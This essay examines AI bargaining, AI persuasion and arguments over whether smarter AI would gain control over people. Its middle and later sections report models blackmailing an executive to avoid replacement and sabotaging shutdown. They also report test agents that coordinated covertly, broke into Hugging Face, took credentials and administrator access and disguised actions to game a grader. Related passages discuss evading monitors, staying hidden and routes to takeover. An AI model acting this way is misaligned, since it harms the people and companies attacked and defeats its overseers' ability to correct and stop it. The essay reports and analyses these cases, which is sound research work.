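In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade their belongings for them. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each employee's agent got $100 to spend. The agents then wrote listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat program, and the employees couldn't intervene.

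Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees rated the results of all four versions before they learned which one counted, then exchanged real goods based on one of the all-Opus versions.

People closed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference is 12 or 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller and for $65 when Opus was.

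The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. Coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

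Perhaps people can't tell when their agent has been outbargained, but they may also have cared about things other than the price. Someone who is glad to get rid of a broken bike might not care much about $27. The traders were also colleagues in a friendly market, and Anthropic compared only two of its own models.

### Brilliance or fewer blunders?

A strong negotiator can gain because it bargains well or because its opponent makes mistakes. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found many mistakes. In its experiments, nine models, most of them now long out of date, haggled over real cars, houses and electronic devices. The seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget.

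To measure the cost of having a weaker agent, Zhu and colleagues compared pairings of models on the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weak models selling to DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, took in about 9.5 percent less on average than DeepSeek-R1 did when selling to a copy of itself. The weakest seller, GPT-3.5, took in 14 percent less. Weak buyers paid only 1 or 2 percent more than strong ones.

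Some of the weak models made errors that any opponent, even a weak one, could exploit. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in almost 12 percent of cases, while DeepSeek-V3 did so in about half a percent. Some buyers told the seller how much they could spend and then agreed to pay more than the list price.

OpenAI's o3 was the best at holding its price as a seller, but it closed fewer deals than most other models, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made more total profit. When two sides agree to a sale, any extra dollar for one comes from the other, but both can lose if they fail to agree.

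Liang and Xu's more recent experiments suggest that the worst mistakes disappear as models improve. In 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, a buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 percent, and the strongest group in none.

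Stronger models also created more value. Leaving aside losses from delay, the strongest group achieved 98.9 percent of the possible gains from trade and the weakest achieved 91 percent. But a more capable model didn't reliably get a larger share of those gains when it faced another company's model. When selling to rival companies' best models, Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27 percent of the gains, the lowest share of any seller, while Google's best model kept 48 percent.

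Models from different companies seem to bargain differently. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got 40 percent of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Within one company's range, the stronger model tended to do better. For example, against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent and the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent.

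This may explain why Anthropic found such a clear advantage for Opus, since both models in its experiment were Claudes. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites Anthropic's experiment and Zhu's among early evidence that less capable agents suffer "predictable losses". That seems right for large capability gaps and for models from the same family, but Liang and Xu's results show that we can't always predict who will lose from which model is more capable.

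An agent's role also affects how well it does. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, found that all 13 models got a larger share of the gains as sellers than as buyers. Models that settled quickly tended to get worse terms. Doubao 2.0 Pro usually closed in about two rounds, while GLM 5.1 took about five and did considerably better.

### The advantage of being able to wait

In Liang and Xu's experiments, patience had by far the largest effect on how the two sides divided the gains. Each agent's instructions included a number for how much that agent lost from delay, and both agents knew both numbers. These numbers accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could explain.

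The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 why patience matters even between perfect reasoners. Suppose two agents divide $100 by taking turns making offers. Each round of delay multiplies the value of the money by $\delta_1$ for the first agent and by $\delta_2$ for the second. A patient agent has a $\delta$ close to 1. Let $x$ be the share the first agent keeps when it makes the offer, and $y$ the share the second agent keeps when it does.

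Each agent should offer the other just enough to make waiting pointless. If the second agent refuses, it can get $y$ one round later, which is worth $\delta_2 y$ now. So $x = 1 - \delta_2 y$, and by the same reasoning $y = 1 - \delta_1 x$. Solving these two equations gives

$$x = \frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}$$

| First agent's $\delta_1$ | Second agent's $\delta_2$ | First agent gets |
|---|---|---|
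| 0.90 | 0.90 | $53 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | $69 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | $34 |

Both agents reason perfectly in all three cases, but the first agent's share doubles when it is the more patient one. An agent that loses a lot from delay can't remove that disadvantage by thinking harder about its offers. It would have to reduce its losses from waiting, perhaps by finding another buyer.

An agent also has to recognise a strong position to benefit from it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) put models in situations where one side had better alternatives or less time pressure, and found that they mostly ignored these advantages. They conceded more from a strong position than from a weak one. A more intelligent agent could presumably make better use of its leverage.

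In Anthropic's market, by contrast, an owner's instruction to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on what the agent paid, or on what it earned once Anthropic took the owner's asking prices into account. This is probably because the instruction changed the agent's manner without giving it a better alternative to a deal, whereas in Liang and Xu's experiments the cost of waiting was part of the game.

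Tests with people have had mixed results. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a study in which groups of people and groups of language models earned about the same in total from a bargaining game. The models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and got more refusals.

### From Diplomacy to persuasion

Some contests require an AI system to win people over. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and often break them. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. But *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a 2024 study of Cicero's play, concluded that it won mainly through strategy and that people were better at persuading and deceiving.

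By 2026 AI systems had become more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person.

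The human persuaders were skilled and had good reasons to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically each held about 10,000 conversations. The table compares the persuaders' effects with those of a chat about a neutral topic.

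| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that none of the 275 people in their first two experiments was more persuasive than the average AI system. They then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters' deficit relative to the AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

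The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. Normally it answered in under a second with almost 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

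So the AI seems to have won because it was fast and could draw on many facts, rather than because it understood people more deeply. Its advantage is still real, because nobody will slow an AI system down in an actual campaign unless a rule or a platform forces them to.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

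Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked to the AI about the charity were no more generous with a new bonus than people who had talked to a canvasser.

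The AI and the debaters also never argued with each other. Each had a participant's full attention, with no opponent to reply. In an election or a parliamentary debate, the other side replies and may have an AI system too. Hackenburg and colleagues add that friends or doctors might be more persuasive than strangers, and that an AI system can't persuade people it can't reach.

### Would a model fight its own operator?

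In all these experiments, the AI systems did what somebody had asked. In 2025, several groups tested what models would do when their instructions or goals conflicted with their operators' plans.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study gave models an email account at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and models from other companies often did the same. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, told OpenAI's o3 to let itself be shut down if a shutdown message appeared while it was solving maths problems. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.

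Critics called these scenarios contrived. The blackmail test gave the model a secret and few other ways to object, and Anthropic itself acknowledged that the setting was artificial. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that models in the shutdown test stopped resisting when told clearly that shutting down took priority over finishing the task. Confusion about conflicting instructions may therefore explain that result better than a desire to survive.

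Even if we take the tests at face value, they are better evidence of what models would attempt than of what they could achieve. The executive was fictional, so he couldn't call the police or ask a colleague to switch the model off.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, presents their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

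About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied a limited amount of private data and obtained login details. Over the following week, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

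The agents were apparently trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They had worked out the answers by other means, but believed that an automated grader would also check their method. METR infers that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI emphasises their search for solutions more. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

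The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include, so they could have handed in the answers they already had. Hundreds of capable agents spent days on a sophisticated attack because they falsely believed the check was there, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

Working together clearly made the agents more powerful. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. This supports Patel's readers, who expected copies of an AI system to cooperate well. But the agents also got in each other's way, and METR found it hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

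The agents' behaviour only partly fits the theory of instrumental convergence. They collected passwords and access that might be useful later, much as Omohundro would have expected. But some agents with little time left volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results could help the others. An agent mainly concerned with its own survival or success wouldn't have done that.

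People were slow to stop the agents. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the agents' messages, but within days the agents had found a way to communicate again. Many of the attacking agents' runs ended on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on July 13. OpenAI received a security alert on July 19 and began shutting down the remaining tests. It later locked away the model behind most of the attack.

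Some details remain uncertain. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR didn't catch the model lying, but says it might not have noticed if the model had lied.

### What it takes to keep what you win

The agents in Anthropic's market were trading for their owners, who got the money. If the agents had been trading for themselves, Opus would have ended the week slightly richer than Haiku. Owners with Haiku could have asked for Opus the next time, but only if they had noticed that they were doing badly.

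For now, a better agent mostly gives its owner an advantage over other people. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that companies could use better agents to manipulate consumers at a scale and speed that no human sales team could match. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that developers might also gain influence, since they decide which positions their models argue for. People could lose a good deal of power in these ways even if no AI system gains control of anything.

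Small gains could turn into real power if an agent reinvested them. An agent that increased its capital by 2 percent with each round of trading would have about seven times as much after 100 rounds. But this only works if others keep trading with it on the same terms and don't get equally good agents, and if the law lets it keep the money. An agent that relies on trade therefore needs other people's cooperation while it is growing.

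An agent that relies on secrecy is more likely to be discovered the longer it operates. Suppose people have a 5 percent chance each day of discovering what it is doing, independent of other days. The probability that it remains hidden for $n$ days is $0.95^n$, which is about 21 percent after 30 days and less than 1 percent after 100. More rounds favour the people looking for it, because they only have to succeed once, whereas in most contests more rounds favour the more skilled player.

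This calculation assumes that the agent doesn't get better at hiding and that people can still stop it once they find it. OpenAI's agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end their runs. But the agents had also gained control over part of that infrastructure, and they had disguised actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined. METR found only small, easily spotted tests of this kind. If later agents could disguise their actions well enough to fool the people in charge, those people might find out too late to stop them.

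## What would have to hold for greater intelligence to become control over humanity?

OpenAI's agents gained a good deal of power in July 2026, but OpenAI could still end their runs. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book doesn't settle, including whether AI systems with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Bales examines part of this question by assuming that AI systems will seek power and get a lot of it, and asking whether people would then lose theirs.

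### Gaining power without taking it from anyone

Bales argues that one party can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing power, whereas a gain in illegitimate power over people is always someone else's loss. If a researcher gets rich by curing cancer, for example, both she and her patients can do more than before. The instrumental convergence thesis is about the power to do things, so we need a further reason to expect people to lose power when a smarter agent gains it.

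An AI system might seek power over people because that power is useful. It could make people work for it, or stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Bales points out that this reason applies only at intermediate levels of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system can't control people, and an extremely strong one has little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their anger. If AI systems improve gradually, some should pass through this zone. But perhaps the zone doesn't exist, because any system that could overpower us would already be too capable to need or fear us.

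Force would also have to work better than trade. Wars are expensive even for the winner, and countries can often buy what they want from each other. People would probably fight back against a system that used force, with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled. If several advanced systems existed, people could ally with some against others.

A system could also harm people without controlling anyone, by taking resources they need, even if they were no threat to it and no use to it. This risk depends heavily on the scope of the system's goals. A stock-trading system that aimed to make as much money as possible, by any means and with no time limit, would have a reason to take everything it could get, while one that aimed to give good advice on one trade within the next minute would have almost no reason to do so. Bales considers it an open question whether training will produce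 goals of the first kind. He adds that many systems with modest goals might together leave people with too little.

People might even keep most of the Earth while AI systems took the rest of the galaxy. Bales suggests this could happen if people had weapons so destructive that taking the Earth's resources wasn't worth the risk of retaliation. Humanity could then flourish here but would have almost no influence over civilisation as a whole. He leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

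Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about how capable AI systems will be and how ambitious their goals will be. He finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, so he calls the matter unsettled. He lists ten claims that bear on it. One is that some AI systems will be much more capable than people at the relevant tasks. Others are that such systems will outnumber people, that people will voluntarily hand them a lot of power, and that force will work better than cooperation. Disempowerment doesn't require all ten to be true, but arguing that AI systems will be smarter supports only one of them.

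### People own nearly everything

A newly built AI system owns nothing and holds no office. In Understanding AI, Lee illustrates how much this can matter with the scientists who helped the Allies win the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard worked on the atomic bomb and Alan Turing on breaking German codes, but none of them gained significant political power. Their ideas were useful only because governments could enrich uranium and intercept enemy messages on a huge scale, so Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman had no trouble staying in charge of people more intelligent than they were.

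The example of Turing and Fermi shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. It is weaker evidence about what a determined rival could do, because both men were on their governments' side and weren't trying to replace those governments.

Writing at AI Impacts, Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace attributes Bob's power to the intelligence of many generations and to a society that lets him use the results. If he were twice as smart as anyone else, he would get a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, but not technology twice as good.

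Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating with each other. But how much power a system gets from society also depends on whether anyone employs it, pays it or listens to it. If it does brilliant work and its owner keeps the money, the owner gains power rather than the system.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and they build a strategy on the difference. Humans could lose control in two steps: more capable systems gain more power, and then powerful systems act against human interests. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step and concentrate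 on the second, by trying to give AI systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first. For example, an accounting program may be capable of planning a fraud, but it can't carry out the plan if it has no permission to move money.

A defender of the takeover argument can reply that a system could earn the resources it lacks, receive them as a gift, or take them. Earning them takes time, and the system can keep its earnings only if the law or a cooperative owner lets it. Receiving them requires trust, and Grace thinks AI systems will be at a serious disadvantage because nobody can be sure what their goals are. A company might prefer a slightly less capable combination of people and simple software to an agent it can't trust, though not if the agent is so good that competitors who use it pull ahead.

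An AI system can steal resources without earning wages or anyone's trust. OpenAI's agents got login details and administrator access that nobody had offered them. But a thief with a stolen banking password can use the money only until the bank freezes the account. A system that relied on theft would have to stay hidden or become strong enough that people couldn't stop it once they discovered it.

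How easily a system could do this depends on its safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor list many, such as limiting a system's access to what its task requires, monitoring it, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set threshold. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that controlling AI systems without first giving them the right goals doesn't seem "particularly hard". The attack on Hugging Face suggests otherwise. Safeguards outside a system work only if people build them properly and notice when they fail, and OpenAI failed to act in time on early signs that its agents weren't working alone and offline.

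### Waiting for experiments

If progress often has to wait for experiments, as Lee argues, thinking faster helps less. A simple formula shows how much less. Let $t$ be the time people would spend thinking about a project, $s$ how many times faster the AI system thinks, $n$ the number of experiments it has to run one after another, and $e$ the length of each. The project then takes

$$T = \frac{t}{s} + n\,e$$

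For example, people might develop a drug with two years of thinking and eight trials of a year each:

| Who runs the project | Thinking | Trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 years | 8 | 10 years |
| A system that thinks 1,000 times faster | Less than a day | 8 | 8 years |
| The same system, if it needs half as many trials | Less than a day | 4 | 4 years |
| The same system, if it needs only one trial | Less than a day | 1 | 1 year |

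Thinking a thousand times faster saves only two of the ten years. Better reasoning saves much more if it reduces the number of trials, so the disagreement is mostly about $n$. Lee reports that Yudkowsky and Soares believe the hard part of designing new organisms is understanding DNA and RNA, not making the tools. If they are right, a system that understood biology deeply enough might need very few trials.

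Yudkowsky has made a bolder claim of this kind about physics, quoted in a discussion at Understanding AI. He suggested that a superintelligence watching a film of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The discussion also includes the point that Newton's theory is strange even without new data, because it makes gravity act instantly, and that the arguments against instant gravity came mostly from thought experiments.

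But Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, not that it would know the theory to be true. Many other theories would fit three frames of film. Einstein completed his theory in 1915, and in 1919 astronomers still had to photograph stars during an eclipse to test it. To build something that works, a system has to find out which of its hypotheses is right, and a human body is much more complicated than the laws of physics.

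Lee also argues against Yudkowsky and Soares using their own account of AI. They say engineers didn't understand intelligence well enough to design ChatGPT, so they had to grow it through training. Lee thinks living things are likewise too complex to design. This is plausible, but ChatGPT also shows that people can get impressive results from something they don't understand if they can run enough trials. Trials take much longer in a hospital than on a computer.

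Some ways of gaining power require no new science. OpenAI's agents needed only days and existing software to break into Hugging Face. Slow experiments are therefore a bigger obstacle to a system that needs new weapons or organisms than to one that can rely on hacking, fraud or persuasion. But even a system that can rely on those methods might have to wait for construction. One of Lee's readers asked whether a superintelligence could manage with existing energy supplies or would have to spend a decade getting permission for another 100 gigawatts.

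### Advice from the second-best system

A person can avoid losing badly to a chess engine by playing the moves a copy of the engine recommends. Lee thinks people could defend themselves against a rogue AI in a similar way. He expects the first superhuman system to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and competitors to have similar systems within months. Developers can also copy a model and give the copy different goals. A rogue AI would therefore have to outsmart "humans advised by the second-best AI", which is much harder than outsmarting humans alone.

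Grace also argues that ordinary tools can give people some of the abilities an AI system would have. In 2015 an AI system that made pictures would have been far faster than any artist, but by late 2022 artists had such tools themselves. She concedes that an ability in one's own head is easier to use than a separate tool. Someone good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries than someone who has to get out a calculator, but anyone can take the time to use one for a big financial decision. By the same reasoning, people with AI tools might do badly in a fast-moving crisis but quite well in a long research project.

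Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. Yet they admit that in chess the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the engine. Deferring is harmless there because the engine has no reason to lose on purpose. In a struggle for control, people who did whatever their AI adviser recommended would depend entirely on its honesty.

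The adviser might not be honest, or might make the same mistakes as the system it is supposed to watch, because companies train their models in similar ways. Suppose people ask three AI systems to check a plan for hidden dangers, and each misses a danger 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only once in a thousand times. But if there is also a 5 percent chance of a shared fault that blinds all of them, the chance that nobody notices is

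$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.1^3 \approx 0.051$$

Adding a hundred more advisers with the same fault wouldn't bring this below 5 percent. METR faced a similar problem when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face, because the AI agents that read most of the transcripts ran on a model that had taken part in it.

AI systems might also cooperate against people. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together without permission, so this isn't far-fetched, at least for systems that one company has trained and given similar tasks. Cooperation would be harder for systems from rival companies with different goals. Military coups often fail because the plotters can't trust each other, and an AI system that betrays its operators gives its partners reason to fear that it will betray them too. Defenders can also examine the inside of an AI system, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, which they can't do with human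 plotters. Narayanan and Kapoor add that progress in AI improves the detection of deception as well as deception itself.

Lee is right that we shouldn't compare the smarter agent with people alone. But his defence works only if people have a system nearly as intelligent as that agent, can tell whether the system is on their side, and have enough time to use its advice.

### How much is left to gain?

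Intelligence has diminishing returns if each further improvement adds less than the one before. Grace gives the example of forks, which get most of their value from having prongs on a handle. If today's forks are already 95 percent as good as they could be, even a superintelligence can't make one twice as good. Other tasks leave little room for improvement because they are too hard. For example, an AI system probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than we can.

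Some uncertainty about an election remains however well one reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe trained teams with simple tools already forecast political events nearly as well as possible. They therefore predict that AI systems won't do meaningfully better than such teams. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution didn't select people in the African savanna for accurate election forecasts, so there is no reason to think we have reached the maximum possible accuracy. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their claim wasn't about biological limits. People forecast better with better polls, training and software, including AI, and the limit itself moves as more data becomes available. This answers Alexander's point about evolution, but it doesn't show that people with tools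 are close to the limit. The only way to find out is to keep comparing them with AI systems.

The evidence on persuasion has moved somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI systems clearly out-persuaded champion debaters and professional canvassers. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because nobody in those experiments had to do so in a serious way. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said in 2025 that getting people to give up a small bonus for charity proves little, since people often donate anyway. But the experiments are some evidence against their claim that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas, because the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

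A small lead can matter in a contest even where there is little left to gain. If a human lawyer's work is 95 percent as good as possible and an AI system's is 99 percent as good, a client who needs a sound contract hardly benefits from switching. But in a trial where the better argument always wins, the AI system would win every case unless the other side hired one too. Grace describes a possible future in which brilliant virtual prosecutors face brilliant virtual defenders and everything stays as it was. But she guesses that there is a lot of room to improve on human performance in the areas that matter, though she doesn't think this is obvious.

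The forum post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that to gain control over humanity, an AI system only has to make slightly but consistently better decisions than any combination of people opposing it. The post uses a rating scale like that of the video game Dota 2, in which 1,500 extra points multiply a player's odds of winning by about three. The best players are about 12,000 points above an average one, so their odds of beating that player are roughly $3^8$, or 6,561 to 1.

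But a player with those odds is more than slightly better. On the same scale, a lead of 150 points gives a player only a 53 percent chance of winning. A lead that small can still become decisive over many independent rounds, as it does in poker, but not if the other side can change the rules or end the game after losing a few rounds. The post also defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition, so the smarter side again wins by definition.

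Nobody knows at what point extra intelligence stops helping, and that point is probably different for hacking, biology and politics. So we can't assume either that a system will keep gaining power as it gets smarter or that people are already close to the limit.

### One system far ahead

A single system might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a takeover of this kind in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their chapter on such a conflict is titled "We'd Lose", and the book's *Resources for Chapter 6* calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent systems "a dicey affair".

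The smarter-wins presumption contributes most on this route, because the two sides are in open conflict and one is much smarter. But it leaves open how much smarter the system would have to be. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI system somewhat better than von Neumann would probably shorten such a project but not replace everyone else. But AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over the world. The outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it they devote to gaining power.

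A system that is slightly better than the best person can sometimes outperform humanity as a whole. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, the first system to solve a 10 has overtaken all of humanity. Grace argues that most large projects aren't like this, because they depend on the work of many people.

The system would also have to build its lead before competitors caught up. It might do so through a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems. Grace replies that feedback loops can be fast or slow, and that technology has long helped to improve technology without an explosion. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them just by improving its own design. For example, a better design can't give a system legal authority, though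 it might help the system get around the law.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that many of Grace's objections disappear if the argument for AI x-risk is changed slightly. They expect developers to keep building more capable systems, because people want to do very hard things, such as preventing all diseases. Competition also makes some goals harder over time. If one party uses a powerful AI system to win an election, the other needs a stronger one to beat it. They argue that some system will eventually be able to take over, even if the first superhuman system can't.

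One critic of this reply said that the ability a system needs for a takeover keeps rising, because people also get better at controlling AI systems and have other systems to help them. Modern weapons make a soldier far more powerful than an ancient one, but no single soldier can conquer the world, because other soldiers have the same weapons. Jenner and Treutlein could still be right if AI systems improve much faster than our defences, but we can't infer that they will from the presumption that the smarter side wins.

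### Many systems in a market

AI systems could instead gain power through ordinary business, as Patel expects automated firms to do. A weaker form of the presumption supports this route too, because an AI system would only have to make somewhat better decisions than its competitors year after year, rather than win a war.

How long this takes depends on the size of the advantage. If automated firms start with 1 percent of all capital and grow by 5 percent a year while the rest grows by 2 percent, they will need about 159 years to reach half of all capital. If they grow by 20 percent a year instead, they will need about 28 years. People would have time to respond in the first case but much less in the second.

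But people could own the automated firms. As long as the owners keep the profits and can replace the systems that run their firms, the market makes owners richer and other people relatively poorer. Humanity would be disempowered only if the systems owned property themselves or the human owners lost real control of their firms. Shareholders might keep voting, for example, but understand so little of the business that they always approve what the AI system proposes. The systems would also need goals that conflict with ours, since firms that keep serving people wouldn't necessarily leave them worse off.

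Grace asks why the same argument doesn't apply to corporations. They pursue goals, seek power and do things no individual can, yet we don't generally expect them to wipe out humanity. Jenner and Treutlein reply that a corporation consists of relatively few people, who want different things and have trouble coordinating, so it can't grow in ability the way AI systems can. This difference is real, and it means that the danger comes from scale and coordination, not just from being smarter than any individual.

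Competition might also push firms to give AI systems too much freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to punish this in many cases. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that social media was different. Everyone can see whose product failed when a car crashes, but researchers still disagree about what harm social media does. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although an army may be especially reluctant to slow down for safety if its rivals don't.

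### Handing over decisions

People might also give up control gradually, without any AI system trying to take it. A company could let AI systems handle its purchasing, then its hiring, then its strategy, because each step saves money. Governments could do the same with taxes, courts and budgets.

The presumption contributes very little here, because people would lose control without any contest. The systems don't have to be smarter than the people they replace, since being cheaper or faster is often enough, and they don't need to want power. Bales notes that using AI in more and more areas could make the world so complex that people struggle to understand or influence it, even if no system seizes power.

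This route requires that people keep handing over decisions after they have begun to lose influence. They may not notice this. They could still legally own the whole economy while finding it harder and harder to get the results they want. Or they may notice but be unable to stop alone, because a firm that went back to human managers would lose customers to competitors.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge, because badly controlled AI systems make too many costly mistakes. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what these systems should do and supervising them, much as factory workers now oversee machines. But they don't think a person can usefully approve every decision, because that person would either approve everything without thinking or lose business to a less careful competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, automatic alarms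 and designs that let people undo what a system has done.

Such a handover would not necessarily be bad. People already depend on large companies and governments that know far more than they do, and most live better than people in the Stone Age, who had more direct control over their own affairs. But AI systems will often pursue a measurable goal that only roughly matches what people want. For example, a shop that maximises sales serves its customers well while they still lack useful things, but serves them badly once it can make more money by exploiting their weaknesses.

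Whether people could then correct the mistake depends on whether they can still do the work themselves. If a tax office uses an AI system but still employs people who understand the tax code, it can switch the system off and manage with some delay. If those people retired twenty years ago and nobody trained replacements, the office still has the legal right to switch the system off, but it can't collect taxes without it.

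## Who has to prove what in the argument?

In a criminal court the prosecution has to prove its case, but people arguing about superintelligent AI have no such rule about which side must prove what. Some expect humanity to lose unless someone can explain how it would win. Others expect humanity to stay in control and want an explanation of how it would lose. Each side can find the other's explanation incomplete and keep its original opinion.

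### How burdens of proof work

Richard Whately, an Anglican archbishop, brought the legal idea into the theory of argument in his *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). A position with the presumption in its favour stands until somebody gives a good enough reason against it. Walker, in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, reports Whately's advice to decide at the start of a dispute which side has the presumption and which the burden of proof. Whately gave the presumption to existing institutions such as the Church, so people who wanted to change them had to make the case. Walker considers this system arbitrary and thinks Whately used it to justify his own religious beliefs. Even if that is unfair to Whately, someone who gets to assign the burden of proof may be able to win without good arguments.

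Whately also saw that presumptions can conflict. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction has to overcome the presumption against change, but can reply that there is also a presumption against restrictions. In the dispute about AI, the presumption that the smarter side wins conflicts with the presumption that things will mostly go on as before, and we can't decide between them by appealing to either one.

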